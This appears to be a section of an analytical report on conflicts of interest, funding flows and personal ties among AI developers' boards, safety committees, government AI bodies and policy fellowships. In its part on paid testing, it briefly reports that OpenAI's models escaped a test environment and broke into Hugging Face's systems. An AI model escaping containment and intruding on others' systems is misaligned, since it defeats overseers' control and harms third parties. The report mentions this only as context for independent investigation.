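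### Directors whose companies buy from OpenAI

David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined OpenAI's boards in July, run Nubank and BNY, which both buy from OpenAI. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign over OpenAI's restructuring, pointed this out in September. The membership map leaves out both companies because neither oversees AI developers.

The campaign found that six of the Foundation's ten directors at the time had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market.

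| Director | Commercial tie | On the SSC? |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Investments in OpenAI partners and suppliers | No |
| Bret Taylor | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models | No |
| Adam D'Angelo | Runs Quora, whose Poe platform is a major OpenAI customer | Yes |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | His investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion AI data-centre fund | No |
| David Vélez | Runs Nubank, an OpenAI customer | No |
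| Robin Vince | Runs BNY, an OpenAI customer | No |

After Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board, six of its 11 directors had listed ties, and the same six people hold six of the nine votes on the Group's board. Only one of the safety committee's five members has a listed tie, compared with five of the six directors outside the committee. This count excludes Kolter's possible role at Gray Swan.

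The direction of payment may not show which party depends more on the other. Sierra pays OpenAI, but Sierra may need OpenAI's models more than OpenAI needs Sierra's business. An OpenAI director whose company was in Sierra's position might resist delaying a model the company was waiting for, or welcome the delay if a faulty model would harm the company's customers.

D'Angelo's tie hasn't prevented the SSC from using its powers. Kolter, who had earlier declined to say whether the committee had ever delayed a release, testified in May 2026 that it had formally requested delays twice. His testimony doesn't show how much commercial interests influenced other decisions.

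OpenAI's website profiles Nubank and BNY as customers, but the size of their contracts isn't public. A company that lists in the United States must disclose dealings worth more than $120,000 in which a director has a material interest. OpenAI reportedly plans to list in 2027 or sooner, so it may disclose some of these figures then. For now, the Group's board decides for itself whether a director's outside business compromises his independence, and Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish the standard it uses.

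### Grants to think tanks and academics

Developers and philanthropists also fund people who study AI or advise on policy. Microsoft's AI Economy Institute offers its senior fellows a $75,000 research gift (Saeed, 2026, *AI Economy Institute Senior Fellows Fellowship Cohort 4 Open*). Anthropic has committed $10 million to Canadian AI research, according to a headline in the news section of its website (Anthropic, 2026). Funders also support journalism, as Semafor reported in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (December 2025).

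The best records come from recipients that publish their own. The Niskanen Center (2026), a think tank in Washington, updates a monthly list of everyone who gives it $10,000 or more, with amounts, start and end dates, and the departments funded. It lists a $1 million grant from the Quadrivium Foundation from January 2026 to March 2028, or about $470,000 a year. But the list leaves out smaller gifts, and donors can ask to remain anonymous, as one did with a gift of $500,000.

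If a recipient publishes nothing, an analyst can search funders' records instead. American foundations name the organisations they fund in their annual tax returns, whereas the public version of a charity's return usually omits its donors' names. Money that a company gives directly, rather than through a foundation, may not appear in either return.

A grant also can't show whether the funder changed the recipient's views or chose a recipient that already agreed with it. The conservative Daily Signal's *AI Claims Political Neutrality—but ‘Election Safeguards’ Partners Are Flush With Left-Leaning Cash* examined the funding of organisations that work with Anthropic on election safeguards. One partner replied that its work influenced its funders' thinking on AI, "not the other way around". Another, the Future of Free Speech at Vanderbilt University, said it had engaged with Anthropic because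 of its own research on chatbots and free expression. The group had reported in 2024 that chatbots were more likely to refuse requests for right-of-centre answers.

Dates can help to test whether a grant influenced a think tank's views. If the think tank published the same recommendations before and after the grant, the funder probably chose it for its views. If its position changed soon after the grant, the analyst has a reason to investigate further, though new evidence could also explain the change.

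### Paid testing and free model access

Outside evaluators can depend on the developers they test for fees, free use of models or early access to unreleased ones. Even an evaluator that refuses fees needs the developer's cooperation, and an unfavourable report could make the developer less likely to invite it back.

In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. METR and Redwood Research later published an independent investigation of how the models had behaved. An outsider could hardly reconstruct such events without access to records that only the developer holds.

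Developers also keep some freedom to decide when to ask for outside help. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's main safety framework provides for third-party evaluations. In a narrower framework from May 2026, written to comply with California and EU rules, OpenAI says only that it "may solicit and obtain input". OpenAI can face penalties in California for breaking the narrower framework.

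An evaluator's report may disclose fees and the terms of access. Tax returns are less useful, because a nonprofit reports its total income from services without naming its clients, and a private testing company files no public return. An analyst can value free use of a released model at its list price. An unreleased model has no list price, so the analyst should record the amount as "unknown", because a zero would imply that the access was worthless.

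The OpenAI Foundation similarly depends on the OpenAI Group, which it oversees. The Group must provide the Foundation with staff and resources free of charge, under an agreement that isn't public. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the Group.

### Who pays for AI fellows in government

The Horizon Institute for Public Service is a nonprofit that places people with technical expertise in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks, and pays them while they are there. According to Semafor, Politico reported in 2023 that Horizon had funded fellows working on AI in the offices of Democratic senators. It described Horizon as "effectively created" by Open Philanthropy, a foundation that manages the giving of Meta co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife. Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*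 noted that Open Philanthropy had also been an early backer of OpenAI.

A later count, in the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, found nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, which doesn't suggest a preference for Democrats. The article also reports placements at the White House and the Departments of Defense and Commerce, and cites the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 as the law that lets nonprofits pay the fellows' salaries.

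Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told the newspaper that the arrangement was a conflict of interest because fellows could work on policies that mattered to their funders. He said the AI industry was placing staff in Congress, although the main funders named in the article are philanthropies. Horizon replied that it does "not take or advance particular policy positions", that its fellows and donors hold a range of views, and that the host office directs each fellow's work.

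The article's best evidence of influence concerns limits on exporting advanced chips to China, a policy that many of Horizon's critics associate with its funders. One fellow supported work on export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another researched them at the agency that administers them. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who hosted a fellow, introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign buyers of top chips. His office did not respond when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped write it. This evidence establishes contact and relevant work, but not that a funder obtained a policy it would not have gotten otherwise.

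The programme has continued to grow. Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* quotes Horizon's 2025 review, in which Horizon counted more than 150 people its programmes had helped move into technology policy over three years. A recent recruitment notice at Rutgers University lists one or two years of funding and salaries from $78,000 to more than $190,000. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a recommendation to donors, reports that everyone who had completed the fellowship by then stayed in policy or public service. To a donor this is a sign of success, but a critic could take it as evidence of lasting influence.

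Other programmes work similarly. fundsforNGOs' *Apply Now for AI Rapid Response Fellowship (US)* (2026) advertised one-year posts in federal offices. The roster's employer column should name whoever pays each fellow's salary, or the fellow will look like an ordinary civil servant.

The original donor can be harder to find. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which compiles grants from tax returns, lists 11 funders that gave Horizon a total of $30.1 million between 2022 and 2024. About 59 percent of that money came through organisations such as the National Philanthropic Trust and Vanguard Charitable, which manage donor-advised funds. Donors to these funds give money to the sponsoring charity and then recommend where it should go, so the tax return lists the sponsor instead of the donor.

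The Washington Examiner attributes the $2.9 million in seed funding to Open Philanthropy, but Grantable's list doesn't show it under that name. The money may have come through another payer, so an analyst who added it to the $30.1 million could count it twice.

### Adding money as a second layer

An analyst can add payments to the membership map as a second layer of links between the same bodies. Each row in the payment file needs a payer, a recipient, an amount, a date and the type of payment. Each payment link is an arrow from payer to recipient.

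| From | To | Amount | Date | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Anthropic | About $10 billion | November 2026 | Share purchase |
| Broadcom | Anthropic | About $1 billion | 20 November 2026 | Share purchase |
| Broadcom | Anthropic | $42 billion | Terms published October 2026 | Offer of finance |
| Nubank | OpenAI Group | Unknown | Customer by September 2026 | Purchases |
| Good Ventures, a Moskovitz foundation | Horizon | $11.8 million | 2023 | Grant |
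| Horizon | Commerce Department | Unknown | Varies by fellow | Staff salaries |

*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter account of the listing, reports the two share purchases. Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, owns shares in it and may lend it money. These roles need separate rows, because subtracting one payment from another could make a very close relationship look small.

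Analysts also need to record promised money separately from payments. Before the listing, Anthropic could ask Google for another $20 billion, subject to conditions. Google's $10 billion purchase reduced the remaining commitment to $10 billion. An analyst who added the purchase without reducing the commitment would record a total of $30 billion instead of $20 billion.

Anthropic and PCAST share no member, but combining the membership and money layers connects them through Alphabet, Google's parent company. Sergey Brin links PCAST to Alphabet in the membership layer, and Google's share purchase links Alphabet to Anthropic in the money layer.

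The path shows that someone advising the president on AI helps run a company with a large financial interest in Anthropic. It doesn't make Brin Anthropic's representative. Google also sells models that compete with Claude, so a policy that helped Anthropic could hurt Google's business.

The New York Times reports that Microsoft has stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Adding links for those two investments and Google's to the 11-body map increases the largest connected group from four bodies to nine, leaving out only the LTBT and California's expert advisers. The LTBT's power over Anthropic's board involves no payment, so it belongs with the arrows that show appointment powers.

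### Why money and shared members don't add up

The layers don't combine well into one score for how closely two bodies are connected, because a shared member and a payment have no common unit. If each counts as one link, Microsoft's $75,000 research gift has the same weight as Google's purchase, which was more than 130,000 times larger. If $1 million counts as one shared member, Google's purchase counts as 10,000 members, and every real interlock on the map becomes negligible.

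The layers can also record the same relationship twice. Spark Capital led a funding round for Anthropic in 2023, and Razavi joined the board. Counting the investment and the board seat separately would suggest two independent connections, but the seat may have been part of the deal.

It is better to report how many pairs have only a shared member, only a money link, or both. OpenAI's two boards have both, because they share directors and the Foundation owns a stake of about $190 billion in the Group, according to Not For Private Gain. Counting that stake and the three investments above, the 11-body map has six pairs with only shared members, three with only a money link, and one with both.

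### How small grants connect nearly everything

Large funders support so many people that a map with no minimum funding amount soon becomes one dense cluster. ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, reports that Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy, chose 28 researchers for its 2026 AI2050 fellowships. If each works at a different institution and the analyst links every pair of institutions with a common funder, this one programme creates 28 × 27 / 2 = 378 links. Most of those institutions may have no other connection to each other.

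Keeping the funder on the map as its own node reduces the 378 links to 28, but all the bodies are still connected through it. A few such links per body can connect most of a field. In a large network with random links, an average of two links per body puts about 80 percent of bodies in a single group, and an average of three puts 94 percent there. Grantable lists 11 funders for Horizon alone.

A minimum amount removes much of this clutter at little cost. With a cut-off of $1 million, Horizon keeps only four of its 11 funders, but those four gave 97 percent of the listed money. A fixed cut-off can still mislead, because $75,000 is trivial to a large university and could be most of a small evaluator's budget. The analyst should therefore also calculate each funder's share of the recipient's income:

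dependence of *j* on *i* = (money *j* received from *i*) / (total income of *j*)

The funder's payments and the recipient's income must cover the same period. Good Ventures gave 39 percent of the money in Grantable's list for Horizon, but this isn't a true measure of Horizon's dependence on Good Ventures, because the list covers several years and may omit other income. A reasonable rule is to draw a link if the funder provides at least 10 percent of the recipient's annual income or the payment exceeds a fixed amount, and to repeat the analysis with higher and lower limits.

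## Finding personal ties and unofficial reporting lines

Rosters and payment records leave out friendships, family relationships and private instructions from one official to another. An analyst who ignores these ties may describe two bodies as separate when the people who run them are close. Studies of company boards suggest how common such ties are and how much they can matter.

### Friends on independent boards

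In the United States, a company director usually counts as independent if they have no financial or family tie to the company or its chief executive. Hwang and Kim (2009), in *It pays to have friends*, added social ties to that test. They studied Fortune 100 companies from 1996 to 2005 and collected biographical details by hand for 1,568 directors and chief executives. A director counted as socially tied if they shared at least two of six things with the chief executive: military service, a university they had attended at about the same time, region of birth, academic subject, industry, or a mutual contact on the board.

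By the usual definition, 87 percent of the boards had an independent majority. When Hwang and Kim also excluded directors with social ties to the chief executive, the figure fell to 62 percent. At the healthcare company Cardinal Health in 2000, for example, ten of the 13 directors were independent by the usual definition, but five of those ten had social ties to the chief executive. One of these five came from the chief executive's home town, had gone to the same university and had given the chief executive's son a job.

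Independence in the usual sense made no significant difference to the chief executive's pay. When most directors were also free of social ties, pay was $3.3 million lower on average, about a quarter of the sample average of $12.8 million. The extra pay associated with social ties was also associated with worse company performance in later years. This is evidence against the possible explanation that companies that are hard to run pay more and also want friendlier directors, who give more advice.

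Chief executives also seem to choose directors who resemble them. Across 81 changes of chief executive, the average share of directors with social ties fell from 27 to 25 percent when the new chief executive arrived, then rose to 28 percent by the third year. The change is small but consistent with such a preference.

Cesare Fracassi and Geoffrey Tate came closer to showing cause in *External Networking and Internal Firm Governance* (2012). They studied ties between directors and chief executives at S&P 1500 companies, formed through earlier jobs, education, or activities such as clubs and charities. They used the deaths and retirements of directors to separate the effect of a tie from a company's other problems. Ties to the chief executive reduced the company's value, especially where shareholders had few other protections. Companies with more of these ties also made more acquisitions that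 lost value.

James Westphal reached a more favourable conclusion in *Collaboration in the Boardroom* (1999), which used surveys of 243 chief executives and 564 outside directors. He found that friendship encouraged directors to advise the chief executive, which could help the company. The studies are compatible if friends are more willing to advise each other but less willing to discipline each other. Friendship with an AI developer's chief executive would then be more worrying in a member of the SSC, which may have to stop a release, than in a member of an advisory council.

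Rules against formal ties can also lead people to rely more on informal ones. In *Are Executive Suite Independence and Board Independence Interrelated?*, Kim and Lu (2019; a different Kim) examined companies that a regulatory change had pushed to appoint more independent directors. Their chief executives became more closely connected to the other top executives, partly through existing social ties. This did not happen where the chief executive instead gained social ties to the independent directors, so one kind of connection seems to substitute for the other.

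A 2002 law tightened the rules on who could serve on audit committees, which check a company's accounts. Hwang and Kim found that 11 percent of the companies whose committees lost members with formal ties appointed replacements with social ties. If an AI developer adopts a stricter rule on formal independence, an analyst should therefore check new members' backgrounds as well as their other seats.

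### What a shared school or employer can show

Hwang and Kim inferred social ties from things people had in common, rather than asking them who their friends were. Each of these proxies has its own weakness.

A shared university is weak evidence of a tie unless two people were there at the same time, so Hwang and Kim required them to have been born within three years of each other. Even then, most students at a large university never meet. Region of birth is weaker evidence still, because the study divided the United States into only six regions, and someone from Texas would match someone from Virginia. A former employer is better evidence if the two people's dates and teams overlapped, but it can't show whether they left OpenAI, for example, as friends or after a bitter argument.

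Requiring two matches reduces these errors but doesn't eliminate them. Suppose two strangers have a 25 percent chance of coming from the same region, 20 percent of working in the same industry, 15 percent of having studied the same subject and 2 percent of having overlapped at university. If the four matches are independent, 11 percent of pairs of strangers will match on at least two.

People who oversee AI have more in common with each other than directors of large companies do. If two of them have a 50 percent chance of sharing an industry, a 40 percent chance of sharing a subject and a 5 percent chance of sharing a university, with the chance for region unchanged, the rule would label 35 percent of pairs of strangers as socially tied. An analyst who applied it to AI bodies would find a close-knit elite even if none existed.

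Missing biographical details can hide personal ties. Hwang and Kim could find the region of birth for only 67 percent of people and the academic subject for 58 percent. They counted directors with missing details as having no tie, so some boards may have seemed more independent than they were.

Indirect ties are even harder to interpret. Knowledge at Wharton describes a study in which David Larcker and colleagues traced connections up to a dozen steps long among 22,074 directors at 3,114 companies. Chief executives benefited from being friends with the people who set their pay, and also from being friends of those people's friends. In a field as small as AI oversight, a few steps would connect almost everyone, so it makes sense to trace ties through no more than one intermediary.

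Proxies, such as a shared school or employer, are best used to decide which pairs of people to look into. They belong in the roster as facts about each person, and should become ties on the map only if there is direct evidence of a relationship.

### The 2017 OpenAI grant

Direct evidence of this kind exists for an important early relationship in AI oversight, between Open Philanthropy and OpenAI. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) explains that the main benefit Open Philanthropy expected was a partnership in which its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week.

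A short section near the end of the page lists personal relationships. The table shows which of the ties a roster could have captured.

| Tie in March 2017 | Would a roster show it? |
|---|---|
| Karnofsky ran Open Philanthropy and was about to join OpenAI's board | Yes |
| Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy | Only if it included staff and advisers |
| Amodei and Christiano lived in the same house as Karnofsky | No |
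| Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela | No |

Five of the six possible pairs among these four people lived together, were related or were engaged. These ties would not change a map of organisations, because Karnofsky's board seat already linked OpenAI to Open Philanthropy. But a reader who saw only that seat would think a funder was supervising its grantee, and would not know that Karnofsky lived with two OpenAI researchers.

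Open Philanthropy treated the closeness as an advantage, writing that "some informal relationships" between the two staffs would help them communicate productively. This is similar to Westphal's argument about friendly directors. A critic could reply that Karnofsky's job was partly to monitor OpenAI, and that research on boards suggests friendship does more harm in monitoring. The page can't show which view is right, because Open Philanthropy wrote it before the partnership began. Open Philanthropy planned to ask later whether the partnership had led to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities", which is the right test.

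The relationship could still have mattered at Anthropic. In 2023, Christiano became a trustee of the LTBT, which elects some of the directors who supervise the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The two men had shared a house six years earlier. Neither the trust's ban on financial stakes nor the usual test for company directors covers friendship. The 2017 page can't show whether they were still close in 2023, so a roster should record the tie only as of March 2017.

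Disclosures like this have become rarer. According to Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, grant investigators must still report relevant relationships internally, and the people who approve grants take them into account. But since August 2017 Open Philanthropy has generally not published these disclosures, and it has removed most of the old ones from its website, keeping a few that people had already discussed in public or that helped explain a grant.

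The surviving disclosures are therefore a poor sample of Open Philanthropy's relationships, because it was more likely to keep disclosures about relationships that were already well known. If a later grant page lists no personal ties, readers can't tell whether any existed.

### An unofficial reporting line at CAISI

Influence can also change through instructions within government. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from 8 November, reports that officials at CAISI had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former government officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Under such an arrangement, all 11 rosters in the map of oversight bodies could stay the same while control over the government's testing of AI models moved to the White House.

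An earlier account differs in some details. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, director of its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. According to a senior Commerce official, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage CAISI.

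The two accounts partly support each other. The Associated Press relied on former officials, while The Information cited people still in the administration, so they probably had different sources. But moving staff to the White House is different from asking them to report there informally. An analyst should record the two claims separately, each with its date and source, and mark both as unconfirmed.

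Kratsios also co-chairs PCAST. If he helps run CAISI, he links the two bodies and raises the number of linked pairs on the map from seven to eight. This link would also join the map's two largest groups, as a PCAST seat for Altman would, connecting seven of the 11 bodies. It should have its own line style and stay out of the main count until an official document confirms his CAISI role.

The link could have practical consequences. The White House told the Associated Press that President Trump had commissioned PCAST to write a report on AI risks. If both accounts are right, Kratsios co-chairs the council writing that report and helps to manage the centre that tests the models.

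Critics told the Associated Press they feared the White House would politicise the centre's work, or that officials would change or play down findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has no permanent director. The government hired one in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months.

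An analyst would normally judge who is right by comparing the centre's reports from before and after the change. That is hard here because the centre has stopped publishing them. Members of Congress were already asking why in August, so the reports stopped before the arrangement that the Associated Press described as recent, but possibly after Lutnick's invitation, which would date from about April. This order of events doesn't show that the White House stopped publication.

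Better evidence would show who chooses which models to test, who approves a report and who can delay it. The Commerce Department and the White House science office must answer Freedom of Information Act requests, although they can withhold some internal discussions. Officials' answers to Congress are another possible source.

### Seventeen interviews about influence on AI policy

Researchers can find out which informal channels matter most by asking people who work in the field. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with experts from government, research and civil society. None of the experts worked for a company that developed general-purpose AI. The researchers showed each interviewee a list of ways industry can influence policy, then asked which were most relevant to AI and whether any were missing.

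The last column of the table below is a judgement about whether a complete, dated roster would reveal each channel.

| Channel | Interviews naming it, out of 17 | Would a roster show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 | No |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings | 13 | No |
| Influence through academics | 10 | Only through posts such as university advisory seats |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 | No |
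| Social or intellectual status | 7 | No |
| Influence through the media | 7 | No |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | No |
| Moves between government and industry | Fewer than 7 | Yes |
| Personal relationships | Fewer than 7 | No |
| Shared group identity | Fewer than 7 | No |
| Public relations | Fewer than 7 | No |
| Influence over private auditors and standards bodies | Fewer than 7 | Only through seats on those bodies |
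| Obstructing procedures | 1 | Only through a seat on the body obstructed |
| Overloading officials with information | 1 | No |
| Private threats | 0 | No |

Membership rosters would not show the two channels of influence that experts named most often. For example, a company that persuades officials to discuss competition with China instead of safety has influenced policy without needing a seat on any oversight body.

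Personal relationships were a less common answer, but Wei and colleagues describe them as important for professional lobbyists. One expert said that an executive's many relationships helped explain why their company had "more voice" in policy debates. Another once asked a small group of researchers, all critical of corporate influence, how many had ever been affiliated with Google's AI lab DeepMind, and a large share had.

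The counts show how many interviews raised a channel, not how much influence passed through it. Experts may recall lobbying more easily because they see it often, and they may not know about some friendships. The sample was small and not random, and the study looked only for harmful influence by companies on US policy. Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured that policy, though many worried about the level of industry influence.

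None of the answers mentioned private threats, but this also needs careful interpretation. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) mapped how large AI companies influence regulation. The University of Edinburgh's summary of that research, *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, reports that companies resisted oversight partly by retaliating against whistleblowers, researchers and lawmakers. Companies may have become more aggressive after early 2024, or the different methods may have detected different behaviour.

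### Where evidence of informal ties comes from

Disclosure forms are the most reliable source for the relationships they cover, but they cover few. Senior US officials list their outside posts, their assets and the sources of their spouse's income. Public companies must report family relationships among their directors and executives, as far as first cousins. The disclosure rule for directors' business dealings also covers anyone who lives with a director, other than tenants and employees. Officials and directors don't have to list their friends on any form, so the most common error is missing a tie.

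Joint publications can reveal working relationships between researchers. The usual error here is to treat everyone on a long author list as close colleagues. A paper with 200 authors creates 19,900 pairs, many of whom may never have spoken. The physicist Mark Newman proposed a correction that divides each author's attention among the others:

strength of tie between two people = Σ 1/(*n* − 1)

The sum runs over the papers they wrote together, and *n* is the number of authors on each. Dario Amodei and Christiano co-wrote two six-author papers, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) and a 2017 paper on training AI with human preferences. Their score is 1/5 + 1/5, or 0.4, whereas one paper with 200 authors would give them 0.005. Publications would reveal nothing about Karnofsky, who wrote neither paper, and little about the lawyers and bankers who sit on oversight bodies.

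Public calendars record official meetings. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues pointed out that 77 percent of senior European Commission members' registered meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry. Calendars are good evidence of access, but a meeting may be hostile, and the friendliest contacts may never appear. Three interviewees said that companies approach policymakers at dinners and other social events. Another doubted that requiring officials to disclose meetings with lobbyists would limit industry influence much.

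An analyst can also ask people about their ties. In a 2006 survey, Westphal and two colleagues gave managers four options: one of your closest friends, a friend, less than a friend but more than an acquaintance, or an acquaintance. They counted the first two as friendship. People forget contacts, exaggerate their closeness to famous colleagues and play down embarrassing ties, so it helps to ask both people separately and record whether they agree. Interviewers who promise anonymity, as Wei and colleagues did, get franker answers but usually can't publish the names that a map needs.

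Court testimony can reveal what confidentiality rules have hidden, as Kolter's testimony about the SSC's requests to delay releases did. Witnesses speak under oath and face questions from the other side. But lawyers ask only about matters that help their case, often years after the events. Companies that have been sued will also seem to have more informal ties than companies that haven't.

Two sources together can give a rough idea of how many ties both have missed. If one method finds *n*₁ ties, another finds *n*₂, and *m* appear in both, the estimated total is

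*N* ≈ *n*₁*n*₂/*m*

If an analyst finds 12 ties in disclosure forms and 15 in interviews, with six in both, the estimated total is 12 × 15 / 6 = 30. The analyst has found 21 different ties, so about nine are missing. This assumes that a tie found by one method is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. In practice, well-known ties tend to appear in both, which makes the estimate too low.

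### Which private relationships to record

Looking for personal ties can easily turn into prying. An analyst should record a private relationship only if the people or bodies involved have disclosed it, or if an official record establishes it. The relationship should also involve someone with a role at a body on the map. An analyst should not guess from home addresses, photographs or social media posts that two people are a couple.

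The ties disclosed on the 2017 grant page meet this standard because Open Philanthropy published them and OpenAI staff reviewed the page beforehand. Disclosures that Open Philanthropy has since removed are a harder case, because copies may survive in web archives. It removed them partly because it thought some had intruded unnecessarily on the privacy of its staff and grantees. An analyst should leave these disclosures out unless the people named in them now hold seats on bodies that oversee each other, and should ask those people for comment before publishing.

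Official disclosures can reveal sensitive personal information. In 2022, the European Union's highest court considered a Lithuanian law that required officials' declarations of interests to be published online. It ruled that naming a person's partner can indirectly reveal their sexual orientation, which EU law protects especially strictly. If the partner has no oversight role, a map can often avoid this problem by recording "household tie" or "family tie" without naming them.

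The rule doesn't apply to the reporting line at CAISI, because how officials supervise a public agency is not part of their private lives. Careful press reports are enough to include it if the map labels it unconfirmed. An anonymous claim that two overseers are dating would not be enough, even if many newspapers printed it.

This standard will leave out some ties that matter. It also makes open organisations look more entangled than secretive ones, because only the open ones provide anything to record. The roster should therefore have a column showing whether each body publishes its members' personal relationships, so that readers don't mistake missing disclosures for independence.

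## Judging whether an overlap is a conflict, and what to do about it

A person has a conflict of interest when a duty or stake in one role could distort their judgement in another, even if they never do anything wrong. By that definition, most people who belong to two AI oversight bodies have at least a small conflict, so flagging every conflict would not help readers find the serious ones.

### Five questions about a shared member

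| Question | Signs of a serious conflict | Signs of a minor one |
|---|---|---|
| What does each body decide about the other? | One can test, fund, block or appoint the other | Their work is unrelated |
| Does the person vote? | Yes, at both bodies | They only observe or advise at one |
| What do they gain or owe? | Pay, shares, contracts, a possible job, or a promise of silence | Travel expenses |
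| What may they disclose? | One body has secrets the other could use | Both work mostly in public |
| Would recusal leave them a workable role? | They would miss most of the important work | They would miss an occasional item |

If neither body decides anything about the other, the analyst can usually stop at the first question. Chris Liddell's seats at Anthropic and at a nuclear fusion company are an example, though that would change if Anthropic wanted to buy electricity from the fusion company.

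A vote matters more on a small body such as the SSC, where one vote in five can decide a close vote, than on the European Union's scientific panel, where one in 60 would rarely change the outcome.

A person who sits on two bodies may pass on confidential information from one to the other, or they may keep it secret even though they know their colleagues at the other body are about to make a mistake.

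The analyst can judge whether recusal leaves a workable role by estimating how much of the body's work the person could still do. Suppose a testing agency handles 40 matters a year, 30 of them model tests. An adviser who withdraws from every test and from two of the other ten matters can work on only eight, or 20 percent. Recusal can also lead to tied votes on a committee, for example when one of five members withdraws and leaves four.

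### What antitrust law covers

Section 8 of the Clayton Act, the 1914 law that followed the Pujo inquiry, bars anyone from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations. It applies to companies with capital and retained profits above a threshold, now a little over $50 million, and makes exceptions where the competing sales are small. The government doesn't have to prove that the shared director did any harm. Usually the director resigns from one of the boards.

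In April 2024, the Justice Department said it was watching for AI competitors that shared board members, according to Bloomberg's *DOJ Is Scrutinizing Rival AI Companies That Share Board Members* (2024). Andrew Forman, a senior antitrust official, argued that acting quickly while the industry was still developing could benefit competition. By then the Biden administration had ended or prevented shared directorships involving at least two dozen companies in various industries.

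Section 8 doesn't cover the most important overlaps in AI oversight. It doesn't apply to a company and its regulator, because they don't compete, or to OpenAI's Foundation and the Group it controls.

Section 8 also has a gap around Anthropic's trust, because an LTBT trustee who joined OpenAI's board would help choose most of Anthropic's directors without being a director or officer of Anthropic. Other antitrust rules could still apply if the trustee passed commercial secrets between the companies. Whether Section 8 covers non-voting observers is unsettled.

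### Rules for officials and advisers

The main rule for US government employees is a criminal law, section 208 of title 18 of the US Code. It bars employees from working on a particular matter, such as a contract or an investigation, that would directly and predictably affect their financial interests. It also covers the interests of their spouse, minor children and any organisation they serve as director, trustee or employee. A government employee who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board therefore has a disqualifying interest in OpenAI's business even if they own no shares. An agency can waive the ban in some cases.

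The law covers temporary experts, known as special government employees, who work for the government for up to 130 days a year. Most people who join an advisory committee for their individual expertise fall into this category. But an agency can also appoint someone to represent an outside group, such as chip manufacturers. Section 208 doesn't apply to these representatives, because their job is to argue for that group. The main safeguard is that the committee as a whole must be fairly balanced.

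Experts on advisory committees can usually discuss rules that affect their employer's whole industry, but the exemption that allows this doesn't cover shares they own in the employer. If Mark Zuckerberg serves on PCAST as an expert, he would probably need a waiver to advise on a rule aimed at large AI developers, because he owns so much of Meta. He wouldn't need one if he serves as a representative. An analyst should therefore check whether a member serves as an expert or a representative before calling their participation improper.

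The European Union has stricter rules for its scientific panel on AI. Under the AI Act, members must be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, must not take instructions from anyone, and must publish a declaration of interests. A director of the OpenAI Foundation would almost certainly be ineligible, whereas US law would let the same person keep a government job and withdraw from certain matters. The European rule is easier to enforce, but it excludes people with current inside knowledge of the most advanced models.

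### Friendship and the Oracle decision

These rules mostly concern money and jobs. In a 2003 case about the software company Oracle, a Delaware court considered whether social ties could also compromise directors. Shareholders had accused the chief executive, Larry Ellison, and three other Oracle directors and executives of selling shares knowing that bad news was coming. Oracle asked two newer directors, both Stanford University professors, to decide whether the lawsuit should continue, and they recommended ending it.

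The professors had close links to the people they were investigating. One defendant also taught at Stanford and had once taught one of the professors. Ellison and another defendant had ties to Stanford through large donations. But both professors had tenure, and nobody showed that they had acted in bad faith or depended on the donors.

The judge, Leo Strine, let the lawsuit continue because the professors had not proved their independence. He wrote that "homo sapiens is not merely homo economicus", reasoning that people care about colleagues and institutions as well as money.

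The burden of proof was crucial because Oracle's committee had to prove its independence, whereas shareholders who challenge an ordinary board usually have to show a reason to doubt it. In a 2004 case about Martha Stewart's media company, Delaware's Supreme Court held that an ordinary friendship or shared social circle was not enough to raise that doubt. A 2025 Delaware law made it even harder to challenge directors of listed companies.

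Strine later ruled for the Oracle defendants on the substance of the case. The professors had recommended much the same outcome, but they were still the wrong people to recommend it. Similarly, an analyst can object to who decided on a model's release without showing that the decision was wrong.

Oversight bodies that meet in private are like Oracle's committee, because outsiders have to trust decisions they cannot check. It is reasonable to expect such a body to demonstrate its independence, rather than critics to disprove it.

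### Paul Christiano at OpenAI and CAISI

Christiano joined OpenAI's SSC in September 2026 while also advising CAISI, according to the OpenAI Foundation. He may since have left the government. In the November podcast interview *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) introduces him as head of the Alignment Research Center and mentions only his past government work. The analysis below assumes he still has both roles.

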